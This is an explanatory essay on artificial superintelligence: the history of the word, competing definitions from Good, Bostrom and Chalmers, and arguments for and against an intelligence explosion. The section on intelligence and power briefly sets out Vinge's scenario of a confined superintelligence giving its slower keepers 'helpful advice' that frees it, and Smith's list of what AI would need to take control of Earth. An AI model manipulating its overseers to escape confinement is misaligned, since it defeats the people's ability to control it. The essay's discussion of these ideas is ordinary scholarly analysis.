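# Artificial superintelligence as a concept: its definitions, its coherence and the charge that it is rhetoric

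## What the word means and what a definition has to settle

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a machine whose general intellectual ability far exceeds that of humans. Most people who use the term think no such machine exists yet, though a few think one does. The full term is new enough that Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2025) listed it in March of that year. By then AI companies were naming it as a goal, and researchers had spent a decade arguing about whether it would be dangerous. Authors disagree about which humans the machine has to outperform, at what, and by how much. Some critics doubt that the word describes anything.

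### From providence to machines

The word "superintelligence" is about two hundred years old and began as a religious term. Nerlich's *Superintelligence* (2024) traces it through the Oxford English Dictionary (OED), whose earliest quotation, from 1822, concerns providence and "the Divine Superintelligence". Merriam-Webster's entry for *superintelligence* also dates the word to about 1822. From 1839 it could mean spiritual or paranormal insight, and around 1876 it gained its everyday sense of unusually great intelligence. The OED's latest quotation, from 2007, is about movie nerds.

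It is harder to establish why the word shifted from describing God to describing clever people when it did. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang offers a guess in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents in J.D. Beresford’s Innovative Work*. In his account, Western thinkers for centuries ranked beings on a fixed ladder of plants, animals, humans, angels and God, so anything above the human was supernatural. Darwin's readers came to picture evolution as a line that could continue past humans, though Darwin himself described branches. Francis Galton then proposed that people could measure mental ability, and by 1905 Alfred Binet had a test for children. A being could now rank above humans on a scale without being a god. The OED's date of 1876 fits this account, though one date is weak evidence for a change in a whole culture.

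People feared that machines would overtake them long before they used the word "superintelligence" for such machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, includes Samuel Butler's warning of 1863 that humans would find themselves "the inferior race" and Alan Turing's prediction of 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Neither passage contains the word. The British statistician Good (1966) used "ultraintelligent" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most authors date to 1965. The roboticist Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, described "super-intelligent mechanisms" that would use their discoveries to make themselves even smarter. Nerlich searched a news database and found "superintelligence" in a 1977 review of *Michaelmas*, a novel about a self-aware computer,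 and in a 1981 article on the coming debate over "creating superintelligence". Those are the earliest results from a single archive, so the use of the word for machines may well be older.

News explainers sometimes credit the mathematician John von Neumann with the word. Business Today's *What is ‘super intelligence’?* (September 2026) says he was the first to use it, in the early 1950s, for machines that surpass human intellect. Given the OED's quotations, he cannot have coined the word, and Business Today provides no quotation to show that he applied it to machines. The likeliest origin of the story is Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, which recalls a conversation about ever faster technological progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The wording is Ulam's, and it mentions neither superintelligence nor thinking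 machines. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), who used "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Von Neumann came nearest to the idea in lectures of 1948 and 1949, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, where he argued that automata above a certain critical size could build other automata "more complex and of higher potentialities than themselves". He was making a claim about complexity and attached no special word to it.

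The word stayed rare until the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Nerlich found that its frequency in Google's corpus of books was flat until about then and rose sharply afterwards. Nerlich also found that its use in news coverage climbed almost vertically around 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### AI, AGI, ASI and the pocket calculator

"Artificial intelligence" has a much shorter history. The word history *artificial intelligence / AI* includes among its early sources an August 1955 proposal for a summer research project at Dartmouth College. The term covers a field and its products at every level of ability, from a spam filter upwards. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine roughly as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks, and ASI is well beyond that. In September 2026, President Trump ordered the US government to write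 "Super Intelligence" wherever it had written "Artificial Intelligence". The Brazilian computer scientist Cleber Zanchettin afterwards drew the same distinctions in Folha de Pernambuco's *Superinteligência ou só um novo nome para a IA?*.

A system that outperforms every human at only one task, or a few, has narrow superhuman performance, which is common and does not amount to ASI, however large the system's lead. A pocket calculator does long division faster and more reliably than any person. *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024) does not even count a calculator as AI, because it only follows rules that a programmer wrote out in full. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but had no other notable abilities.

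People could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether superintelligence exists, because they may differ on whether a large enough collection of narrow leads over humans adds up to it. In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that in effect it already has, because machines now read, write, program and do mathematics while keeping the computer's old advantages in memory and speed. Smith grants that their abilities are "jagged", with humans still ahead in places, but points out that the same is true of people, who have worse working memory than chimpanzees and are still considered generally intelligent. Business Today, by contrast, reserves the word for a machine that excels at everything from mathematics to language at once, and calls such a machine hypothetical.

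### Five questions for any definition

Every definition of ASI settles five things, explicitly or by default: whom we compare the machine with, on which tasks, how far it must surpass them, what resources it may use, and whether we judge it by its results or by its inner workings.

Whether a machine counts as superhuman depends on which humans it is compared with. In August 1978 a chess program from Northwestern University played the chess master David Levy, who had bet ten years earlier that no computer would beat him within a decade. Moravec reported that the program won one game and drew another, but that Levy won the match and the bet. An earlier version had already earned a rating in the expert range, so most people who know the rules would have lost to it. The program was therefore superhuman at chess compared with a typical person, but not compared with Levy. Similarly, a machine might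 outdo the best living physicist and still fall short of a thousand physicists with a laboratory, let alone humanity as a whole.

As for tasks, Merriam-Webster's definition covers anything that surpasses humans "in overall intelligence or in some particular measure of intelligence". The second criterion includes Deep Blue, and perhaps the calculator. A definition that excludes them has to require a wide range of tasks, and it is hard to say how wide. If the machine must outperform humans at every intellectual task, a single trivial exception disqualifies it. Requiring only most tasks means counting them, and there is no agreed way to do that. Chess, for example, could count as one task, or its openings and endgames could count as two. A machine's rating can also depend heavily on the choice of test. Salim's example is a 2024 image generator, which would rate very highly because 99% of people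 could not draw its pictures, and very poorly because it gave people deformed hands.

Definitions of superintelligence describe how far it must exceed human intelligence in words rather than numbers. Vinge requires only "greater than human intelligence", while Bostrom requires an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". In chess, ratings can make "much" precise, since a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten points out of every eleven. Nobody has a rating system for general wisdom or social skill, which are both on Bostrom's list of fields, so calling an intellect "much smarter" in them is a matter of impression.

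Definitions of superintelligence tend to leave out resources, meaning the time, tools and copies each side may use. A calculator is better than a person at division only if the person doesn't have one too. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, so a machine that beats unaided humans may not beat humans with tools. Time raises a harder problem. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs very fast "weak superhumanity" and contrasted it with a better kind of mind. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to one human insight, and presumably it wouldn't. But a human-level mind that does a thousand years of work in a year would far outperform any human under most deadlines, and a definition has to specify whether that counts as superintelligence. Copies raise the same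 issue, since a program can run on many machines at once, as Moravec pointed out. Comparing a single copy with a single person can easily give the opposite result from comparing everything that a given budget buys on each side.

A definition must also settle whether to judge a machine by its results or by its inner workings. Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, uses results: a machine is superintelligent only if no human can think of a course of action that would serve the machine's own goals better than the one it picks. How the machine works doesn't matter under this definition, and Bostrom also leaves that open, along with whether it is conscious. Moravec, by contrast, once proposed a measure of the machinery. He defined a device's computing power as log₂ *N* / *t*, in bits per second, where *N* is the number of equally likely states the device could move to next and *t* is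 the time the move takes. By his figures, a human brain has a computing power of about 40 trillion bits per second. A pocket calculator, which is better at division than any human, comes last on his chart, below a living sponge. Few people would now define intelligence that way, but the example shows that the two approaches can rank the same devices very differently. Arguments that a chatbot "only matches patterns" are also about workings, so a high test score does not answer them unless both sides have agreed to judge by results.

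### Five complaints, and why one does not prove another

People who object to the concept of ASI are often making different objections, sometimes within one paragraph. There are at least five:

- The concept is contradictory, so that nothing could fit it. A definition that required a chess player to beat every possible opponent, exact copies of itself included, would fail in this way.
- The concept is vague: in some cases nobody could tell whether it applies, even knowing everything about the machine. A system that outdoes every chemist by miles and every novelist by a hair is such a case if the test is "much smarter than humans".
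- It is untestable, because no observation within our reach would settle the matter. Nerlich comes close to this complaint in suggesting that superintelligence may be "something you believe in" and not something you recognise.
- It is physically unrealisable, as a machine would be if it needed more energy for its first answer than the Sun will ever give off.
- People use the word rhetorically, to persuade or impress. Trump's stated reason for dropping "artificial", that it makes the intelligence sound fake, concerns how a word sounds and not what any machine can do.

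A contradictory ASI is also unrealisable, because nobody can build a thing whose description contradicts itself. Otherwise, each of these objections needs its own evidence. A spaceship faster than light is a clear enough idea, and we could test for one with a good clock, but physics as we know it forbids building it. The word "tall" is vague, but tall people exist. The number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun at noon today is definite, though no one will ever check it. A salesman who calls a chess program stronger than any grandmaster may be using the phrase purely to sell and may still be right.

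Critics and defenders both lose track of the difference between whether superintelligence is coherent, whether it is possible and whether talk of it is rhetoric. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, is more careful than most. It grants that a being with the greatest possible ability along every dimension of intelligence is logically possible. It then argues that nobody knows how to build one, and that such a being might need so much computing power and time that its answers would come too late for a problem like climate change. If the argument works, it is a good reason not to count on such a machine, but it does not show that the idea is incoherent or even that physics rules the machine out. It also does not apply to more modest versions of ASI, which need only be well ahead of us. The charge of rhetoric is the easiest to overextend, because evidence that a company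 says "superintelligence" to attract investors is evidence about the company's motives and does not settle whether superintelligence is possible.

### Intelligence and power

Many discussions of ASI move from what a machine could work out to what it could do to us without distinguishing intelligence from power. Intelligence is roughly the ability to solve problems and find means to ends. Power is the ability to bring things about in the world, and it depends on money, tools, legal rights, allies and physical strength as well as thought. A virus has no intelligence but can kill millions. Victor Stott, the child genius in J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), has intelligence beyond any adult's comprehension but little power. Chiang describes the novel as generally considered the first fictional treatment of superhuman intelligence. In it, a wealthy patron warns Victor that the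 ignorant can always fall back on brute force, but Victor does nothing about it and dies as a result.

Vinge thought that superior intelligence would very readily turn into power. He compared a confined superintelligence to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The argument has some force, but it assumes that the masters ask for advice and act on it, and that thinking longer can make up for being unable to go and look. Arbital expects a great deal of superintelligence but still insists that it "is not omnipotent" and may be unable to count the Sun's atoms exactly. Smith, in Noahpinion, lists what he thinks AI would need before it could take control of the Earth, much of which is equipment: permanent autonomy and long-term memory,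 highly capable robots, and full automation of the chain that produces AI. He adds that humans took over the planet with worse short-term memories than chimpanzees, so a machine might not need to surpass humans at everything to do the same.

A definition can measure what a machine achieves in the world or only how well it reasons. If it measures achievement, the same program will rate higher once somebody gives it a bank account and a robot arm, although its reasoning has not changed. A machine could easily meet a definition based on reasoning alone and still be at the mercy of the people around it, as Victor Stott was.

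## Good's ultraintelligent machine of 1965

The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker alongside Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He wrote the definition in the early 1960s, and philosophers and AI researchers still quote it. Most of his paper is about how brains store and recall meanings, and only a few pages discuss the machine. Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

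### What the definition includes

The comparison class is any single person, including the best in each field, but not a team or an institution.

Good's definition requires a machine to be "far" better than humans at all intellectual activities. Nothing could meet this requirement if it were read literally, because some activities leave no room for improvement. Any attentive adult can learn to play noughts and crosses without ever losing, and no machine can far surpass such a player except in speed. Good can hardly have meant to rule out every possible machine this way, and the definition is easily repaired by requiring the machine to be far better wherever there is room to be. Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, dismisses the whole idea as science fiction but grants that it involves no contradiction, and the repaired definition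 does seem free of contradiction. How far humans can be surpassed in a given activity then becomes a question of fact, and the answer matters a good deal in the case of designing machines.

Good put no limit on the machine's resources. He gave it a large conventional computer to command and a multimillion-dollar information store, but his definition gives the human competitor no such aids. That makes the human a weak competitor, because Good expected people working closely with computers to do the best intellectual work until such a machine existed. He mostly judged intelligence by results rather than inner workings, since his definition refers to intellectual activities, which are things one does. But he also wondered in passing whether some whales might be ultraintelligent, because of an estimate that they have three times as many neurons as humans.

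The only number Good gave for the machine's superiority was an estimate of its monetary value. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth £100 billion or more to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he added that "the sign is uncertain". He thought the machine would by definition be worth far more than Keynes, but the definition doesn't guarantee this, because the value of advice depends on whether anyone takes it.

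A machine is not ultraintelligent if it fails to pull ahead of humans in even one intellectual activity that leaves room to do so. Showing that a machine is ultraintelligent is much harder, because nobody has a complete list of intellectual activities to test. The systems that Smith calls superintelligent in Noahpinion don't meet Good's definition, because Smith grants that humans are still ahead of them in some areas.

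### From "all" to an explosion

Good moved from the definition to an "intelligence explosion" in a single sentence, which is easier to assess in steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine far surpasses every person at designing machines.
4. So it can design a machine better than itself.
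5. That machine can do the same in turn, and so on, until machines have left human intelligence far behind.

Writers now call this process, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one, recursive self-improvement. Good thought that because of it, the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition concerns the machine's motives, which his definition does not restrict.

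Step 3 follows from the first two by logic alone, but step 4 needs more support. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) supplied it in *The Singularity*. People designed the machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. A better designer than people can improve on that, and so can improve on itself. But people design computers in teams and whole industries, while Good's machine only has to surpass individuals. It could be a better engineer than anyone alive and still be less capable than the thousands of engineers who built it. Good (1962) partly answered this in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Machines could exchange information so much faster than a committee can talk that many of them could act as one, and whether to count them as one machine or several would be "a matter of definition". Enough copies might well outdo an industry, but Good's definition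 of an ultraintelligent machine does not guarantee that anyone could afford them.

Step 3 also depends on the word "all". If the machine only had to far surpass us at most intellectual activities, machine design could be an exception. The machine might then write better symphonies and legal briefs than any person but contribute nothing to its own successor. Anyone who weakens "all", as Bostrom later did with "practically every field", has to show separately that the machine excels at machine design.

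Yet an explosion does not require superiority at everything, since a program that could only design AI, but did so better than the whole industry, could start the same sequence. Good had assumed much less in 1962. He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a small further percentage of the cost, a "baby Newton". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that point he expected an "explosive development in science", meaning progress far faster than any in the history of science.

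A baby Newton would be a very gifted human mind in a machine, which still falls short of ultraintelligence. In 1965 Good explained how a machine already far more intelligent than us might produce one more intelligent still, but not how we would get the first. On that question he offered only a guess about cost. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, but he gave no reason for the figure.

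### Chalmers's three levels

Chalmers replaced the single threshold with three. He defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless a disaster, deliberate prevention or lack of interest gets in the way. Because he starts at the human level, he does not assume a machine far beyond us when arguing that there will be one.

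The three levels require different kinds of measurement. To recognise AI+, we only have to rank minds. To recognise AI++, we have to compare distances, such as how far a person is above a mouse, which a ranking does not include. The step from AI+ to AI++ also requires percentages, because it relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is roughly that a designer who is 10% more intelligent can design systems that are at least 10% more intelligent.

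If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth will be over a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement will never exceed about 21%. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, so Good's steps alone don't establish whether the result would be an explosion or a modest improvement that levels off.

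The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the steps from one machine to the next might keep shrinking. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that the argument's premises include a minimum size for each step. That makes the argument valid, but it remains to be shown that each machine can manage a step of that size. Chalmers had also conceded that the argument works on some scales of intelligence and fails on others. If we replace each score with its logarithm, steady gains of 10% become equal steps, and each is a smaller percentage of the total than the last. He therefore limits the argument to scales that match our intuitive judgements of intelligence. Those judgements are a weak guide, because few people have any intuition about whether one machine is 10% or 40% more intelligent than another.

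### Doing without a single intelligence

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity at all, and Chalmers tried to free the argument from that dispute. In place of intelligence he puts any capacity *G* that amplifies itself, with programming ability as his example. Let *G*(*x*) be the amount of this capacity that a system *x* has, and let *G*′(*x*) be the highest amount in any system that *x* is able to create. *G* amplifies itself, starting from us, if two conditions hold:

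- We can create a system with more *G* than we have.
- Among the systems that follow, one with *k* times as much *G* as another also has at least *k* times as much *G*′.

Suppose we build a machine with δ times our *G*, where δ is greater than 1. By the second condition, the best machine it can build has at least δ times the *G* of the best machine we can build. The best machine we can build has at least as much *G* as the one we did build, so its successor can have at least δ² times our *G*. The third machine can have at least δ³ times our *G*, and the *n*th machine at least δⁿ times.

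Intelligence does not appear in this derivation. People usually care about some other capacity, which Chalmers calls *H*, such as the ability to do science or to make peace. *H* will rise with *G* only if the two are linked, but the link can be loose. It requires only that for any level of *H*, some level of *G* guarantees it. He finds such a link more plausible for science than for happiness, but adds that good designers might be able to design happy systems without being happy themselves.

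This version avoids the dispute about intelligence, but it no longer leads to ASI. It leads only to a machine far better than us at programming and whatever goes with programming, and that machine's abilities could be very uneven. General superiority would also require links between programming and all our other abilities. Chalmers calls the strength of these links an open question and warns that correlations found among humans may not hold among machines. The argument also still depends on the proportionality thesis, which is now part of what "self-amplifying" means, so we need evidence about programs that write programs to settle whether programming ability is self-amplifying.

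The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence that humans devise would be distorted by a human point of view. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about. That is a fair answer for *H*, which we choose because we care about it, but a poor one for *G*, which has to be whatever helps to build better machines, even if nobody values it or has a name for it.

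### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will then grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He argues that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and that there are good reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that researchers use up the easy ideas first. Between 1971 and 2014, the amount of research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold. Bottlenecks also limit improvement. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole computation is only ten times faster. Energy, capital and the laws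 of physics set further limits.

Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Turing, suggesting that a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person let Turing design a computer when the average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also points out that the example concerns design ability, not intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems. If so, a mind can be more intelligent in general but worse at the design work on which the intelligence explosion depends, a possibility that Good had ruled out by including the word "all" in his definition.

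A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of the paper, gives a good reply to the objection about ideas. Progress can speed up even if each improvement is harder than the last, because the machines doing the research are improving too. Suppose each doubling of intelligence takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the research the machines do in a year. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the research done in a year grows by only a factor of 1.2, each doubling takes a quarter longer than the last and growth slows down. Whether growth speeds up depends on both rates, so harder ideas alone cannot rule out an explosion. The commenter aims this reply at one of Thorstad's blog posts and acknowledges that the paper avoids the mistake.

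Thorstad (2022), in a draft with the same title, called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published abstract calls them "undersupported". Thorstad still thinks the hypothesis is false, but says his objections do not show that an explosion is physically impossible. They weaken the concept of an ultraintelligent machine even less, because Good's definition sets no time limit. A machine that took engineers two centuries to develop would meet it as well as one that appeared overnight.

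The objection that bears most directly on the concept is about measurement. Thorstad notes that computing power has grown exponentially while performance at chess, Go, weather prediction and similar tasks has improved linearly at best. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, and anyone who thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent should explain what that means. This demand is reasonable, but his own evidence from chess and Go also depends on the choice of scale. If a chess program gains 400 rating points a decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a given opponent grow exponentially, by about tenfold each decade. Neither scale is the only correct measure of chess ability, so whether the program's ability is exploding depends on which one is used.

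One way to avoid this problem is to measure work instead of intelligence. The same commenter under *Summary* suggests asking how cheaply AI can supply the equivalent of a year of a human researcher's work, which at least has a natural unit. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect about a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can replace human researchers, even without recursive self-improvement. That would be explosive in Good's 1962 sense. But it might take only a very large number of machines, each about as clever as a good human scientist, and none of them would be ultraintelligent by his 1965 definition.

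## Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Good's definition excludes a crowd of merely clever machines, however large, but the definition in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* might include it. Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence thinks as a human does but much faster, collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds working together, and quality superintelligence thinks better. Most of the philosophical argument concerns quality superintelligence, because it is hard to say what "better" means other than faster or more numerous.

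### From 1998 to 2014

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997; published in a journal in 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect far ahead of the best human brains in "practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cortical tissue grown in a laboratory. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998) used nearly the same definition and added a human brain with extra circuitry to the list of possible superintelligences.

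Bostrom gives two general definitions in the 2014 book. The first, which is tentative, is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chapter later he applies the word to intellects far better than "the best current human minds" in many very general areas of thought, and admits that this is still quite vague. "Many" domains is a weaker requirement than "practically every field". The phrase "of interest" leaves open which domains matter, and Bostrom says in a note that a very fast system able to do everything except dance a mazurka would still count. "Current" ties the comparison to people of the early twenty-first century, so the standard does not rise if later generations become more intelligent.

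In two bigger changes from his 1998 definition, Bostrom allows a system of many minds to be superintelligent and no longer requires a superintelligence to be wise. He imagines an organisation of superbly coordinated workers who can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but who neglect some danger that destroys them all. He counts this organisation as a superintelligence if its problem-solving ability is high enough. The 1998 definition would have excluded it both for being an organisation and for lacking general wisdom. Dropping wisdom makes the concept easier to apply, since people rarely agree on who is wise, but "superintelligent" then no longer implies good judgement about the things that matter most.

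### Speed

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer model of a particular human brain, running on fast hardware. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes his illustrations. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. If you thought ten thousand times faster than your friends and one of them dropped a teacup, you could watch it fall for several hours, with time to order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (A cup actually falls a metre in a little under half a second, which would feel like an hour and a quarter,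 so the nap would have to be short.)

Such a mind could not make the cup fall any faster, and that limits what it could do with its speed. Suppose a research project takes ten months, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the thinking in under seven hours, but it still has to wait a month for the experiments. The project now takes about 1.009 months, so it goes only about 9.9 times faster. If thinking speeds up by a factor of *s*, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

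1 / (0.1 + 0.9/*s*).

That gives 5.3 when *s* is 10 and 9.2 when *s* is 100. The result never reaches 10, however large *s* becomes, because the month of waiting remains. This is the same arithmetic as Thorstad's bottleneck in computing.

Fields differ greatly in how much of their work is waiting. A commenter in *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of drug trials, in which researchers have to follow patients for years to learn all the effects. Astronomers have to wait for some events that happen only once a decade. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a human could therefore do epidemiology hardly any faster, but it would get nearly the full benefit of its speed in pure mathematics, which involves almost no waiting.

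The calculation assumes that the fast mind runs the same experiments as a human would. But it would have far more time to plan each one, and if better planning halved the waiting, the project would go nearly 20 times faster. How much waiting the mind can avoid depends on the subject and on its judgement, so thinking faster does not guarantee any saving.

This machine thinks a thousand times faster than a human, which easily meets Bostrom's definition if only thinking counts as the work of an intellect. If whole research projects count, it is less than ten times faster, and Bostrom's definition requires a speed-up of several orders of magnitude.

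### Collective

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Bostrom regards firms, academic communities and humanity as a whole as collective intelligences, but not yet as superintelligences. They do best at work that people can split into parts, do in parallel and check separately, such as building a space shuttle or running a chain of hamburger restaurants. Other work is hard to divide, and *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would finish only a little sooner than one.

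Bostrom illustrates collective superintelligence with MegaEarth, an imagined planet with our technology and a million times our population. If at least one in every 10 billion people is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth has at least 700,000 of them alive at once. He expects its inhabitants to develop ideas and technologies very quickly, and so counts its civilisation as a collective superintelligence.

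The first commenter in *Superintelligence 5* doubts that genius increases with numbers in this way. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, while today's far larger number of trained composers has not produced a thousand recognised Mozarts. The commenter estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much, so total output hardly changed. The commenter blames organisation, because scientists can absorb only so many new results. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries, and one who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, says each experiment was much harder than the last.

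Both explanations suggest that 700,000 Newtons would achieve far less than 700,000 times what one would, but they don't show that MegaEarth would fall short of superintelligence. If scientific output grew only with the square root of population, a million times as many people would still produce a thousand times as much. MegaEarth would fall short only if output had nearly stopped growing with population. Counts of "significant" advances are poor evidence of that, because people may recognise only a fixed number of great discoveries per generation, however many are made.

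Bostrom measures collective superintelligence against the present. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended with the last ice age, and he says that on this basis alone present-day humanity approaches superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. In *AI will not "launch" again*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) remarks that one could say superintelligence has been under way for the 10,000 years people have had writing. Bostrom also allows that language, and perhaps writing, may have raised our collective intelligence enough to qualify. The two differ mainly over the baseline. Bryson compares us with people before writing, so superintelligence began long ago, while Bostrom compares against the world of 2014, so it would take something like MegaEarth.

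### Quality

Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He concedes that this is murky, since nobody has encountered a mind above the top of the human range. He explains it by analogy with animals, saying it would surpass us in intelligence by at least as much as we surpass elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

The analogy works only if our lead over animals does not come from speed or numbers, and Bostrom argues that it doesn't. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than ours. Neither ants, which live in large, well-ordered societies, nor chimpanzees trained intensively by humans have complex language, but small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers do. He concludes that much of the difference comes from particular features of the human brain. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise simple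 tunes but are otherwise normal, which is further evidence that some talents need their own circuitry. If so, there may be useful talents for which no human has the circuitry.

Bostrom claims that each form of superintelligence could, over time, develop the technology to create the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach". A very fast mind could do centuries of research on how to build a better one. The people of MegaEarth could improve their communications until they formed a single mind, and a quality superintelligence could design faster hardware. The claim is weaker than it sounds because, as Bostrom points out, humanity has the same indirect reach if we can ever build any of the three, though a superintelligence would get there faster.

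The least certain part of the claim is that speed could lead to quality. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight, and a fast human mind might likewise never reach the insights needed to build a better kind of mind. But building a mind does not require being able to think its thoughts. Evolution produced human brains without understanding anything, so a fast mind with enough computers might build a better one by trial and error.

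### Deutsch's argument from universality

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks there is no better kind of mind to find. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that any other computer can run, apart from limits of speed and memory.
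2. People can remove those limits by using whatever technology gives another mind its speed and memory.
3. The only remaining way for another mind to surpass us in kind would be to have concepts that we could not grasp even with unlimited hardware.
4. There are no such concepts, so humans and machines with general intelligence can understand the same things.

*David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion of Deutsch's view, supports the fourth step by quoting at length from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that this amounts to saying the world is not explicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural. He thinks the analogy with animals fails because humans have crossed a threshold and can create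 explanations of anything explicable. In his view, a mind that can already do this can gain only speed and memory.

Most computer scientists would accept the first step, but the fourth is much less secure. A world that only a superhuman mind could explain would still be explicable and need not contain anything supernatural. Deutsch must claim that humans are universal explainers as well as universal computers, and computing something is different from understanding it. One participant in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* says they could follow the rules to compute an enormous value of a mathematical function, given an endless notebook and endless time, and still not understand the result. Another points out that a counterexample would be hard to find, because a human cannot think of something no human can think of.

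### The objection that it is only better equipment

A 2026 essay reaches a conclusion close to Deutsch's and proposes replacing "superintelligence" with "super-equipped intelligence". It notes that when leading researchers explain why machines will surpass us, they cite faster processing, more memory, instant sharing of knowledge and self-improvement. The essay argues that none of these is a new way of thinking.

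The observation is fair for speed and collective superintelligence, but Bostrom never presented those as new kinds of thinking. The essay makes two further arguments against quality superintelligence. One relies on the author's theory that intelligence is the resolving of conflicts between demands, which can be done in exactly eight ways. On this theory, a better mind would use the eight ways more efficiently but could not discover a ninth. The author grants that the theory may be wrong, but asks what a ninth way could be.

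Even if the theory is right, it does little to weaken Bostrom's concept. The eight ways are supposed to cover any system that faces limited resources and incomplete information, which includes chimpanzees. By the same reasoning, humans are only super-equipped chimpanzees. Describing humans that way doesn't make the difference between us and chimpanzees any smaller, and Bostrom's analogy requires only that difference.

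The author's other argument is about explanation. It holds that a mathematician has not produced a better proof if no colleague could ever follow it, and that any expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time. The author concludes that if a machine's results are intelligent at all, we can come to understand them. This conclusion depends on the learner having enough time, and a proof made up entirely of steps that a student could check might still take longer than a lifetime to read.

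### Possible in principle, impossible in a lifetime

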